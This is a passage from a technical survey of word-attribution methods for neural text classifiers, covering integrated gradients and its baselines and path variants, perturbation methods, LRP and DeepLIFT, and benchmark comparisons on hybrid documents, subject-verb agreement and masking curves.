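This property is called completeness. It holds because the terms add up to the output's slope at each point on the path, and integrating that slope gives the total change in the output. If the output is a probability instead of a logit, the values add up to the difference in probability.

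Completeness can also be used to check the arithmetic. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the correct total, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. The ranking of words may stabilize in fewer steps than the sum. In *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, Enguehard (2023) raised the number of steps from 50 to 250 for a BERT sentiment classifier. The error in the sum fell from 0.304 to 0.055, but comprehensiveness rose only from 0.345 to 0.352.

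Completeness is weak evidence of faithfulness, since a method that gave the entire difference to the first token would also satisfy it. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore add other requirements. Two networks that compute the same function must get the same scores, a feature that the function ignores must get zero, and the scores for a weighted sum of two networks must be the same weighted sum of their scores. Only methods that integrate gradients along some path always meet all of these requirements. Among single paths, only the straight line also guarantees equal scores for two features that play the same role and have the same values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports three further sets of axioms that lead to the same method, but notes that each characterization fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. None of them determines which baseline to use.

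### Reducing *d* values to one, again

Integrated gradients still produce *d* numbers per token, so they need an aggregation rule just as the plain gradient does. The usual rule is to add them up, which keeps completeness. An L2 norm destroys it. Suppose that the logit for "positive" is 0.1 at the baseline and 1.0 for the text "superb film", with these invented values:

| | superb | film | Total |
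|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | (0.8, 0.6, −0.2) | (0.6, −0.5, −0.4) | |
| Sum | 1.2 | −0.3 | 0.9 |
| L2 norm | 1.02 | 0.88 | 1.90 |

The sums add up to exactly the rise of 0.9 and show that "film" counted slightly against the prediction. The norms add up to 1.90, which corresponds to nothing in the model, and make "film" look almost as important as "superb".

Not all papers follow the usual rule. *Locally Aggregated Feature Attribution on Natural Language Model Understanding* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines the integrated-gradients score as the sum of the *squared* entries, which loses both the sign and completeness. Plotting code can also change a score's sign. Potts sums the entries but subtracts the sentence's average score before drawing the highlights, so a word that supported the prediction less than average gets a negative score.

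### What counts as a missing word

For images the usual baseline is a black picture. Text has no obvious equivalent, and researchers have tried several:

- **Zero vectors.** Sundararajan and colleagues recommend these. They concede that a text of zero vectors isn't a valid input, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so that zero is the limit of unimportance.
- **Padding tokens**, which fill up short texts so that a batch has equal lengths.
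- **Mask tokens**, which BERT learned to replace with a suitable word during pre-training.
- **The unknown-word token**, which stands in for words outside the vocabulary.
- **The average embedding** of the whole vocabulary.

Sundararajan and colleagues say a baseline should give an output near zero and carry no signal of its own. Enguehard argues that the padding embedding fails the second requirement because it could lie close to a meaningful word, whereas the mask embedding had to stand in for every word and so should be about equally far from all of them. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024) tested the first requirement in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*. Their model's output was 0.07 for a text of 100 mask tokens and 1.12 for 100 padding tokens. For a single token, the outputs were almost the same (1.36 for mask and 1.40 for padding), so the mask's advantage seems to depend on length.

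The argument for using the mask as a baseline is still incomplete for BERT, because pre-training hides only some of a text's words at a time, and a text made up entirely of masks is unlike anything the model was trained on. The argument is much stronger for a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens at every position. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the mask as a baseline for such a model, and adds that autoregressive models, which predict each token from the ones before it, have no trained baseline of this kind.

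Special tokens are best kept the same in the baseline as in the input. In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) keep the classification, separator and padding tokens unchanged in every baseline they test. The difference between input and baseline is then zero for those tokens, so their score is also zero.

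Bastings and colleagues found large differences between baselines when they used integrated gradients to look for planted words in BERT. With zero vectors as the baseline, integrated gradients did no better than gradient × input in that test, for a reason related to layer normalization. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) tries to reduce the dependence on any single baseline by sampling baselines, and connects this to weighting some parts of the path more than others.

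### Paths that stay close to real words

Even with a good baseline, integrated gradients relies on gradients at points that correspond to no word, such as the vector halfway between the mask embedding and the embedding of "dull". Sanyal and Ren (2021) object in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* that the model never learned to handle such vectors, so its gradients there may be meaningless.

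Their alternative path moves from one real word to another. The algorithm starts at the word's embedding and looks for a suitable "anchor" word among its nearest neighbours in the vocabulary. It then adjusts any entry of the anchor's embedding that doesn't lie between the word and the baseline, so that each entry moves in only one direction along the path. The adjusted vector becomes a point on the path, and the search continues from the anchor. Completeness still holds, as it does for any path that joins the baseline to the text.

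Sanyal and Ren tested this on BERT, DistilBERT (a smaller model derived from it) and RoBERTa (a retrained variant), each on three sets of film reviews. With a padding baseline, comprehensiveness for DistilBERT on SST2, a set of single sentences from reviews, rose from 0.248 to 0.310. They report better results than earlier methods in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. This slightly overstates the improvement, since another gradient method had better sufficiency for BERT on SST2. The careful choice of neighbours also probably does not explain the gain. When they picked anchors at random from the entire vocabulary, about nine-tenths of the improvement in log-odds remained for DistilBERT on IMDB. Log-odds here measures how far the predicted class's log-probability falls when the top words are masked.

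Enguehard raised a different objection, which is that the standard method moves every word at once. Halfway along the path, the whole sentence consists of half-words, and its meaning may have little to do with the original. Sequential integrated gradients handle one word at a time: every other word stays in place while the word in question travels from the mask embedding to its own. Enguehard compared the three methods with both baselines. These are the comprehensiveness values for BERT:

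| Method | SST2, padding | SST2, mask | IMDB, padding | IMDB, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.235 | 0.345 | 0.117 | 0.302 |
| Discretized | 0.292 | 0.287 | 0.192 | 0.207 |
| Sequential | 0.393 | 0.392 | 0.352 | 0.364 |

Changing the baseline from padding to mask improved the plain method more than switching to the discretized path did. With the mask, the plain method had higher comprehensiveness than the discretized one in all nine combinations. This is evidence against the idea that points between words are the main problem. The sequential method ranked first for BERT, but for RoBERTa on IMDB it scored 0.404, below the plain method's 0.441.

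There is a simpler way to describe what the sequential method computes. By completeness, a word's values add up to

$$s(e) - s(e \text{ with word } t \text{ masked})$$

which is exactly the score that occlusion gives the word, and occlusion needs no gradients at all. Enguehard then divides all of a sentence's scores by the same number, which doesn't affect the ranking. Apart from errors in approximating the integral, sequential integrated gradients therefore rank words in the same order as masking them one by one. Enguehard's comparison doesn't include occlusion, but its results are in effect evidence for occlusion, obtained at a much higher price.

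Later variants haven't clearly improved on plain integrated gradients with a mask baseline. Sinha Roy and Kundu space their points evenly along the straight line, move each to a nearby word and use the mask baseline. For DistilBERT on SST2, they report comprehensiveness of 0.389, against 0.248 for plain integrated gradients. But Sanyal and Ren obtained the 0.248 with a padding baseline, so the comparison changes both the path and the baseline. Enguehard got 0.445 in a closely matched set-up just by giving the plain method a mask baseline.

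*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) adds the main components of the difference between baseline and input first and the finer ones later. On text, it matched or trailed plain integrated gradients in three of four settings. It did better in the fourth, BERT-large on IMDB, but gradient × input beat both. The paper presents the method as mainly for images. Aghababaei and colleagues compared several methods for getting word scores from a RoBERTa model that measures how goal-oriented a text is. They chose plain integrated gradients for its performance and computational requirements.

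Averaging gradients along a path doesn't always help either. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) compares 20-step integrated gradients with gradient × input on six autoregressive models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. It replaces the top-scored tokens with zero vectors and measures the drop in the log-probability of the correct next token. Gradient × input did clearly better in six of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, and integrated gradients did clearly better in one. In the other five, the two methods were within 0.01 of each other. The test used next-token prediction rather than classification, and 20 steps is at the low end of what Sundararajan and colleagues recommend.

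### Averaging over noise or over similar texts

SmoothGrad averages gradients around the text instead of along a path. It adds random noise to the embeddings *n* times and takes the mean of the resulting gradients:

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla s(e + \epsilon_j), \qquad \epsilon_j \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

SmoothGrad aims to remove erratic variation in the gradient, not to fix saturation. In the example at *x* = 2, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would almost never reach the sloping part of the function, so the average gradient would stay at 0. With a standard deviation of 1, about 16% of the samples would fall below 1, and the average gradient would be about 0.16. SmoothGrad has no completeness property, its noisy points don't correspond to words either, and the averaged gradient still needs an aggregation rule. *GrAInS* (2025) tried plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated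 gradients for choosing which tokens to use in steering a model's behaviour, and found integrated gradients the most reliable.

Zhang and colleagues average over similar texts instead. Their method, Locally Aggregated Feature Attribution, has three steps. It finds the texts in the dataset whose vectors in one of the model's hidden layers lie closest to that of the text in question. It computes a gradient score *m* for every token in all of these texts, namely the sum of the squared derivatives. Finally, it raises the score of each word *w* according to the scores of similar words in the neighbouring texts:

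$$m(w) + \frac{\lambda}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{1}{T_j} \sum_{k=1}^{T_j} m_{j,k}\, \kappa(w, w_{j,k})$$

Here *M* is the number of neighbours, $T_j$ is the length of neighbour *j*, κ measures the similarity of two embeddings and λ sets the weight of the neighbours. The motivating example is a computer's product description, where the plain gradient does not identify the memory size as important but the gradients for similar products do.

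A score that borrows from similar texts may no longer explain the one prediction. Zhang and colleagues argue that this borrowing does not violate faithfulness, because the model was trained on the same data. But a model can use memory size for one product and not for the next, and the borrowed score would then be wrong for the second. The method seems better suited to finding what a model generally uses to classify a kind of text.

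### Occlusion, Shapley value sampling and LIME

Perturbation methods need only the model's output. They change the text, run the model again and compare.

**Occlusion** removes or masks one token at a time and scores it by how much the output falls. It misses redundant words. In "a superb, wonderful film", removing either adjective may barely change the prediction, so both score near zero even if the prediction depends on at least one of them being present.

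**Shapley value sampling** deals with this by testing each token in many contexts. The algorithm draws a random order of the tokens, starts from a fully masked text and restores the tokens one at a time in that order. It credits each token with the resulting change in output, and the token's score is its average credit over many orders. Within each order the credits add up to the difference between the output for the full text and the output for the masked one, so completeness holds for any number of sampled orders. Sampling more orders makes the individual scores more precise. An exact calculation would need all *n*! orders of the *n* tokens, which is feasible only for very short texts.

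**LIME** creates a few hundred or a few thousand copies of the text with random subsets of tokens masked or deleted, and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear model that predicts the output from which tokens are present:

$$\min_{\beta} \sum_j \pi_j \Big( s(z_j) - \beta_0 - \sum_t \beta_t z_{j,t} \Big)^2$$

where $z_{j,t}$ is 1 if copy *j* contains token *t* and 0 if not, and the weight $\pi_j$ is larger for copies that resemble the original. The coefficient $\beta_t$ is the token's score. A text of 200 tokens has 201 unknowns, so 100 copies can't determine them without further constraints. Bastings and colleagues tried 100, 1,000 and 3,000 copies and saw most of the benefit by 1,000.

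The phrase "never dull" shows how these methods differ. Suppose the logit for "positive" is 0 with neither word, 0 with "never" alone, −2 with "dull" alone, and 1 with both.

| Method | never | dull | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1 − (−2) = 3 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 4 |
| Shapley values | (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5 | (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5 | 1 |
| Linear fit, all four copies weighted equally | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

Occlusion counts "dull" as positive, because the phrase would lose its praise without it. The Shapley value is negative, because it also covers the order in which "dull" appears first and does its damage alone. Both are correct descriptions of this model. The linear fit agrees with the Shapley values here, but it predicts a logit of 0.25 for the full phrase when the true value is 1. No choice of two coefficients can represent the way that "never" reverses "dull". (LIME's usual weights would favour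 the full phrase and change the numbers somewhat.)

Shapley values and integrated gradients can also disagree, even though both are complete. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min($x_1$, $x_2$) with a baseline of zeros and the input (1, 3). Integrated gradients assign the whole output of 1 to $x_1$ because it is the smaller value all along the path, while Shapley values give each input one half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results somewhat subjective. They also worry that the partly restored inputs used to compute Shapley values may look very different from the training data, and this concern applies equally to LIME's copies.

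### What each method costs

The table gives the number of passes for a text of 200 tokens. The times assume that passes run one after another at the speeds reported in *Jacobian Scopes*, which are 0.069 seconds for a forward pass and 0.027 seconds for a backward pass on one graphics card. Those speeds come from a single example with a language model, so only the ratios between the times matter.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Time (seconds) |
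|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient, any aggregation rule | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| SmoothGrad, 50 noisy copies | 50 | 50 | 4.8 |
| Integrated gradients, 100 steps | 100 | 100 | 9.6 |
| Occlusion | 201 | 0 | 14 |
| Sequential integrated gradients, 10 steps | 2,000 | 2,000 | 192 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 3,000 | 0 | 207 |
| Shapley value sampling, 25 orders | about 5,000 | 0 | 343 |

The backward pass takes little compute because it only has to reach the embeddings and doesn't compute gradients for the model's parameters. Running many copies in one batch shortens all the larger times, but long texts are still slow to score. Enguehard needed about five days to score 2,000 IMDB reviews with the sequential method on BERT, or roughly three and a half minutes per review.

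Occlusion needs one forward pass per token, plus one for the full text, whereas the number of integration steps doesn't have to grow with the length of the text. At these speeds, occlusion is faster than 100 integration steps for texts of up to about 140 tokens. For a 20-token sentence, occlusion takes 21 forward passes, or about 1.4 seconds.

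## Documents stitched together from different classes

Poerner and colleagues tested attribution scores on mixtures of texts whose classes they knew. They split the test documents into sentences, shuffled the sentences and joined them ten at a time into hybrid documents. The classifier assigned each hybrid document to a class, and each attribution method scored every word for that class. A method's accuracy is the share of hybrid documents in which its top-scored word came from an original document of the predicted class.

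Suppose a hybrid document contains two sentences from a medicine newsgroup and eight from other groups, and the classifier predicts "medicine". A method gets a hit if the word it ranks first comes from one of the medicine sentences, such as "dosage", but not if it comes from another sentence, such as "engine" from a post about cars. The test deletes nothing, so each sentence stays grammatical even though the document as a whole makes no sense. It also needs no human annotation, so it is easy to reuse. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024), for example, joins human-written and machine-written sentences to test explanations of detectors.

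### The networks and the scores

Poerner and colleagues used Yelp reviews, which are positive or negative, and posts from the 20 newsgroups dataset. For each dataset they trained a CNN, an LSTM, a GRU (a relative of the LSTM with fewer gates) and two quasi-recurrent networks, which combine convolutions with a simpler recurrent step. Test accuracy was 95 to 97% on Yelp and 70 to 74% on the newsgroups. They discarded a hybrid document if the classifier predicted a class that none of its ten sentences came from. This removed 14 to 20% of the newsgroup documents and almost none of the Yelp ones.

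Their eight gradient scores come from three choices with two options each:

- the output is the logit or the probability;
- the gradient is the one at the text itself, or the average over 50 points on a straight path from zero vectors;
- the aggregation rule is the L2 norm or the dot product with the embedding.

Combining the averaged gradient with the dot product gives integrated gradients, summed over entries as usual. The L2 norm of the averaged gradient is a different score, because it leaves out the multiplication by the difference between the input and the baseline.

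Poerner and colleagues also introduced LIMSSE, a perturbation method that adapts LIME to networks sensitive to word order. LIMSSE samples 3,000 random substrings of one to six consecutive words from the text, instead of deleting random words as LIME does. It then runs the classifier on each substring and, like LIME, fits a linear model to the outputs.

Two other competitors, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT, work backwards through the network as a gradient does, but with different rules. LRP starts with the logit and divides it among the neurons of each earlier layer. Suppose that neuron *j* receives the sum $z_j = \sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j$ and outputs $a_j = g(z_j)$. LRP passes the neuron's relevance $R_j$ back in proportion to what each input added to the sum:

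$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j$$

A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. If three inputs contribute 3, 2 and −1 to a sum of 4, and the neuron's relevance is 2, the inputs get 1.5, 1 and −0.5. A word's score is the total relevance of its embedding's entries.

The relation to gradient × input becomes clear if we write each relevance as $R_j = a_j c_j$. The rule then turns into

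$$c_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, \frac{a_j}{z_j}\, c_j$$

The ordinary backward pass has the same form but uses the slope $g'(z_j)$ where LRP uses the ratio $a_j/z_j$. For a ReLU, which outputs max(0, *z*), the slope and the ratio are both 1 when *z* is positive and both 0 when it is negative, so LRP gives the same scores as gradient × input. For tanh, they differ. At *z* = 3, the slope is about 0.01, but the ratio is about 0.33 because the ratio is the average slope between 0 and 3. A saturated tanh unit therefore doesn't by itself reduce a word's LRP score to nearly zero.

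LSTMs and GRUs also multiply signals by gates, and the rule for sums doesn't cover products. In *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) proposed giving all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate, and Poerner and colleagues adopted this rule. DeepLIFT applies a similar calculation to the difference between the network's activations on the text and on a baseline, here zero vectors.

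### Results on hybrid documents

These are the accuracies for scores based on the logit, leaving out the quasi-recurrent networks:

| Score | Yelp, GRU | Yelp, LSTM | Yelp, CNN | Newsgroups, GRU | Newsgroups, LSTM | Newsgroups, CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | .69 | .70 | .66 | .20 | .22 | .21 |
| L2 norm | .61 | .67 | .68 | .45 | .25 | .79 |
| L2 norm of averaged gradient | .71 | .69 | .70 | .58 | .26 | .82 |
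| Gradient × input | .88 | .81 | .86 | .79 | .59 | .89 |
| Integrated gradients | .84 | .85 | .87 | .81 | .60 | .89 |
| Occlusion, one word | .80 | .74 | .61 | .78 | .60 | .82 |
| LRP | .92 | .91 | .86 | .82 | .79 | .89 |
| DeepLIFT | .91 | .94 | .87 | .82 | .78 | .89 |
| LIMSSE | .94 | .93 | .91 | .85 | .83 | .89 |

A random word scores .69 on Yelp because there are only two classes, and the predicted one usually supplies most of the words. The L2 norm did worse with the GRU, where its top word came from a review of the other class in 39% of documents, compared with 31% for a random word. Yet gradient × input, which uses the same gradients, reached .88.

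Poerner and colleagues think the norm did badly because it cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. In a mixture of reviews that the classifier calls positive, "awful" may have as large a gradient as "superb", and the norm would then rank them equally. This fits the Yelp results, where the norm of the plain gradient was near chance for all five networks. It also fits the CNN's result on newsgroups, where the norm came much closer to gradient × input (.79 against .89). With 20 topics, most words from other groups probably have little effect on the logit for medicine, so there is less evidence against the class for the norm to rank highly.

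That explanation doesn't fit the LSTM on newsgroups as well. Poerner and colleagues built those documents in the same way, but the norm's accuracy fell to .25. Gradient × input, which keeps the sign, also did much worse there than LRP, so something about the LSTM's gradients must be part of the problem. Poerner and colleagues had suspected saturated tanh units, but integrating the gradient raised the accuracy only from .59 to .60. They suggest that 50 steps may have been too few. The experiment didn't include the absolute value of gradient × input, which discards the sign but still uses the embedding, so it can't separate the effect of losing the sign from the effect of ignoring the embedding.

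For CNNs, LRP and gradient × input have the same accuracy on both datasets in the table, as expected, since the two methods are equivalent for these models. The CNN uses ReLUs and takes the maximum of each filter over the text, so its logit is linear within a small region around the input, and the gradient describes exactly how the logit changes there.

The choice of output also mattered. On Yelp, gradient × input did better with the probability than with the logit for all five networks, and for the CNN its accuracy rose from .86 to .95. The Yelp classifiers had two logits, so a network could raise the probability of "positive" by lowering the "negative" logit, and the gradient of the "positive" logit would miss this. LRP and DeepLIFT start from a single logit, which probably lowered their accuracy on the Yelp CNN too. On newsgroups, the logit did as well as the probability or better.

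Occluding one word at a time did worse than chance on the Yelp CNN, perhaps because reviewers often state their verdict several times. Hiding seven neighbouring words at once raised the accuracy from .80 to .92 for the GRU and from .74 to .93 for the LSTM.

LIMSSE did best overall on hybrid documents, but the test suits it unusually well. Its substrings are at most six words long and usually lie within one sentence, so it mostly measures how the classifier responds to short phrases in isolation. This works well when neighbouring sentences are unrelated, unlike those in a real review.

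The test's answer key also contains errors, as Poerner and colleagues acknowledge. A positive review may contain a complaint, and it will almost certainly contain neutral sentences. If the classifier predicts "negative" because of a complaint in a five-star review, a faithful method will highlight the complaint, and the test will count this as a miss. Poerner and colleagues therefore advise against taking the absolute accuracies too seriously but consider the comparisons between methods valid. Trusting the comparisons seems reasonable for gaps as large as .25 against .83, but less so for differences of a few points.

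### Finding the subject of a verb

Sentiment and topic often depend on short phrases. To test methods on a task that requires longer connections, Poerner and colleagues used subject–verb agreement in sentences from Wikipedia. The network reads everything before the verb and predicts whether the verb will be singular or plural. In "the link provided by the editor above [encourages]", "link" determines the answer. A method gets a hit if it ranks the subject first. The four recurrent networks predicted the verb's number correctly about 99% of the time, and the accuracies below cover only those correct predictions.

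LIMSSE fell to between .62 and .67, depending on the network. Always choosing the word just before the verb gave .66 or .67, so LIMSSE was no better than a rule that ignores the network. LIMSSE goes wrong in the example because the network treats a six-word substring that contains "editor" but not "link" as a singular subject, which leads LIMSSE to credit "editor". LRP scored .86 to .91, and DeepLIFT and one-word occlusion both scored .85 to .91.

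Among the gradient scores, the L2 norm ranged from .19 to .63, with random choice at .27. Integration helped more here than on hybrid documents, raising the dot product's range from .56–.81 to .78–.90. Poerner and colleagues recommended LRP and DeepLIFT for both kinds of task, and LIMSSE only for tasks that can be decided from short phrases. They considered the dot product, with or without integration, a good alternative for CNNs and possibly GRUs.

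Words other than the subject can also be clues to the verb's number. In "few if any events in history [are]", the word "few" is a sensible reason to expect a plural verb, but a method that ranks it highest doesn't score a hit. Accuracy can also be low because the network itself uses the wrong noun. *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (2020) ranked words by the absolute value of their relevance in an LSTM language model. The subject came first in 65% of simple sentences but in only 16% of sentences with an object relative clause, such as "the author that the guards like". We can't tell from the 16% alone whether the method or the network was at fault.

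### A task with known answers, and another test on sentiment

In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019), Arras, Osman and colleagues avoided the uncertainty by training LSTMs to do arithmetic. Each input was a sequence of pairs of numbers. In two of the pairs, the first entry was a relevant number. In all the others, the first entry was zero and the second was an irrelevant number. The network had to output the sum of the two relevant numbers or, in a second version, the first minus the second. A faithful score should therefore rise with the first relevant number and, for subtraction, fall with the second, and it should be zero at all other positions. Arras and colleagues trained 50 LSTMs for each version, each with a single hidden unit.

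On addition, the scores from gradient × input, occlusion and LRP all correlated almost perfectly with the two numbers. On subtraction, the correlations were 0.98 and −0.99 for gradient × input and about the same for LRP. For occlusion they were 0.99 and −0.69, and only a quarter of its total score fell on the two relevant positions. Arras and colleagues suggest that the network behaved unpredictably when one relevant number was missing because it had always seen two in training. They left gradient norms out of the results because these performed poorly.

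LRP's results depended heavily on its rule for gates. Its correlations on addition were above 0.999 when the signal received all the relevance, but dropped to 0.29 and 0.51 when gate and signal each received half. This may explain why Ancona and colleagues had earlier reported weak results for LRP on recurrent networks. They used ordinary backpropagation for the products of gate and signal, and Arras and colleagues consider those results inconclusive for that reason.

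In a second experiment, Arras and colleagues removed up to three words per sentence from film reviews and measured the change in accuracy. The classifier, a bidirectional LSTM that Li and colleagues had used for their heat maps, chooses among five grades of sentiment. For sentences it had classified correctly, they removed the highest-scored words first, which should lower accuracy. For misclassified sentences, they removed the lowest-scored words first. These should be evidence against the true class, so removing them should raise accuracy. In the table, 0 is the effect of removing random words, and 100 is the effect of removing words in the order given by occlusion based on probabilities.

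| Score for the true class | Highest-scored words first | Lowest-scored words first |
|---|---|---|
| Squared L2 norm | 35 | −18 |
| Gradient × input | 66 | 31 |
| LRP | 97 | 49 |
| Occlusion, logit | 96 | 50 |
| Occlusion, probability | 100 | 100 |

The −18 supports Poerner and colleagues' explanation of the norm's failures. A word that contradicts the true class has a large gradient, so the norm ranks it near the top. Unimportant words such as "the" end up at the bottom, and removing them corrects fewer mistakes than removing words at random. Occlusion's perfect result deserves less weight, because the test does almost exactly what occlusion does. LRP came close to that result on the highest-scored words with a single backward pass.

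### Mosaics for transformers

All of these results concern networks that transformers have largely replaced. *TextFocus* (Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar idea to three DistilBERT classifiers. Each "mosaic" combined sentences from a target class with an equal number from other classes, using only sentences that the model classified correctly on their own. Mosaics had four sentences for SST-2 and for Emotion, a set of tweets labelled with six emotions. Mosaics for the longer IMDB reviews had two, because DistilBERT accepts at most 512 tokens.

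The TextFocus score takes all tokens into account, not just the top one. Positive scores belong in sentences of the target class and negative scores in the others. With amounts averaged over each sentence's tokens, the measure is the correctly placed share of the total:

$$\text{TextFocus} = \frac{P_{\text{target}} + N_{\text{other}}}{P_{\text{target}} + N_{\text{other}} + P_{\text{other}} + N_{\text{target}}}$$

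where *P* is the size of the positive scores and *N* the size of the negative ones. (The paper's own definitions leave the negative sums negative, which must be a slip, since correct scores would then cancel each other out.) Scores scattered at random give about 0.5. As a check, Mariotti and colleagues computed integrated gradients for an untrained model on SST-2 and got 0.51, compared with 0.91 for the trained one.

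Of the six methods, two did clearly better than chance:

| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.918 | 0.830 | 0.943 |
| LIME | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.845 |
| Plain gradient, gradient × input, DeepLIFT, Gradient SHAP | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

Mariotti and colleagues call integrated gradients the best method overall, though LIME did better on IMDB. They tried five special tokens as baselines for integrated gradients. All five worked well, and the unknown-word token worked best.

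Mariotti and colleagues used the signed mean for the plain gradient, so its chance-level result is not evidence about gradient norms. One sentence of their paper calls the method "Gradient L2", but the description of the methods clearly specifies the mean. Since the sign of each embedding entry is arbitrary, one would expect a score near 0.5. Gradient norms did far better when Bastings and colleagues planted label-deciding words in BERT's training data.

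The result for Gradient SHAP is harder to understand. This method adds noise to the input, picks random points on the path from the baseline, and averages the gradient times the difference between input and baseline. Without the noise, it would converge on integrated gradients, so a gap between 0.5 and 0.9 suggests that the noise overwhelmed the signal or that something else was wrong with the set-up. The gap is also a reason for some caution about the DeepLIFT result.

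The failure of gradient × input, at least, has independent support. Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *B-cos LM*, ran a closely related test on BERT. They joined confidently classified texts from different classes, cut to equal length, and measured how much of the positive score for each class fell on the text of that class:

| Method | AG News (topics) | IMDB (sentiment) | HateXplain (hate speech) |
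|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Gradient × input | 45 | 49 | 47 |
| Sequential integrated gradients | 65 | 59 | 66 |
| LIME | 80 | 60 | 58 |
| Shapley value sampling | 83 | 71 | 67 |

Gradient × input was slightly below 50 on all three datasets, although it had been among the better scores on recurrent networks. Attention weights are the same for every class, so their average over the classes is always 50, however well they pick out the words that matter. A gradient norm in a single-logit model would get 50 for the same reason. Tests that mix classes therefore measure only whether a score assigns evidence to the right class, which is narrower than whether it finds the words that influenced the output.

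The agreement test doesn't have this limitation, because a method only has to find the subject. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, repeated the test with BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3 on about 29,000 sentences. They computed importance scores for the difference between the logits of the two verb forms, such as "is" and "are". A method got a hit if the subject was among its top two tokens. AttnLRP in the table is a version of LRP that also passes relevance back through the attention weights. For the gradient norm, they tried the L1 norm and the squared L2 norm and reported the better of the two.

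| Score | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | .080 | .277 | .241 |
| Gradient norm | .775 | .592 | .283 |
| Gradient × input | .292 | .262 | .365 |
| LRP | .688 | .738 | .690 |
| AttnLRP | .775 | .705 | .884 |

On BERT, the ranking from the recurrent networks was reversed. The norm tied for first, and gradient × input found the subject in fewer than a third of sentences. The ranking was also reversed on GPT-2, but on Llama the norm was barely better than chance and gradient × input did somewhat better. The LRP variants did well on all three models. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the results varied so much between model families with mostly similar components.

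## A comparison across three tasks and three architectures

In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) compared nine scores on three tasks, with a CNN, an LSTM and BERT for each task. They applied the same measures to all three networks, which makes it easier to interpret rankings that change from one network to another. They trained every model five times from different random seeds and averaged the results.

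People had already highlighted the important words in all three datasets. In e-SNLI, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and "An adult is walking away, empty-handed", the label is "contradiction" and the highlighted words are "holds a stick" and "empty-handed". The other two tasks are to classify the sentiment of film reviews and of tweets. The last three columns give each model's F1, a measure of accuracy that weights all classes equally.

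| Task | Test texts | Tokens per text | Highlighted tokens | BERT | CNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 9,824 | 27 | 5 | .892 | .768 | .793 |
| Film reviews | 199 | 835 | 56 | .856 | .773 | .567 |
| Tweets | 2,748 | 21 | 10 | .781 | .730 | .727 |

The film reviews are the weak spot. There are only 199 of them in the test set, the LSTM barely learned the task, and the average review is much longer than the 512 tokens that BERT accepts. (The paper's tables call this dataset IMDB, but it is a much smaller collection than the usual IMDB dataset.)

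Six of the nine scores come from gradients. Saliency, InputXGradient and guided backpropagation each produce *d* numbers per token, which Atanasova and colleagues reduced to one score with a mean and to another with an L2 norm. Guided backpropagation modifies the gradient by replacing negative values with zero whenever the backward pass reaches a ReLU. The mean of InputXGradient ranks tokens exactly as gradient × input does, and its L2 norm is the product norm. The other three scores are occlusion, Shapley value sampling and LIME. The study did not include integrated gradients.

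### Five properties

Atanasova and colleagues measured five properties of each score, and only one of them is called faithfulness.

Agreement with human rationales is the average precision of the ranking against the words people highlighted, so it measures plausibility. Atanasova and colleagues include it because they assume people find explanations that match human rationales easier to understand, but acknowledge that it doesn't show whether the scores explain the prediction.

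Confidence indication measures how well the scores reflect the model's confidence. If a model is confident, tokens should have high scores for the predicted class and low scores for the others. The procedure computes each token's score for every class, subtracts the scores for the other classes from the score for the predicted one, and adds up the differences over the text. A logistic regression then predicts the model's confidence from this sum, and the measure is the average error of that prediction. Norms are at a disadvantage on this measure because a norm cannot be positive for one class and negative for another.

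Rationale consistency tests whether two models that process a text similarly also get similar attribution scores for it. Atanasova and colleagues measured the distance between two models' internal activations on the same text and the distance between their attribution scores, then calculated the rank correlation between the two distances. They included untrained models so that some pairs would be very different. Dataset consistency applies the same test to pairs of texts in one model. Both measures assume that similar activations mean similar reasoning. This is questionable because the activations are averaged over layers and neurons, so two models could have similar averages and still rely on different words.

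The fifth property is faithfulness, measured by the area under the threshold–performance curve, or AUC-TP. The calculation has four steps:

1. Rank the tokens of every test text from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Replace the top 10% with a mask token, then the top 20%, and so on up to 100%.
3. Compute the model's F1 on the whole test set at each of the eleven levels, from 0% to 100%.
4. Plot F1 against the percentage masked and take the area under the curve.

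Here is an invented example for a model that starts at an F1 of .90 and falls to .20 when every token is masked:

| Masked (%) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
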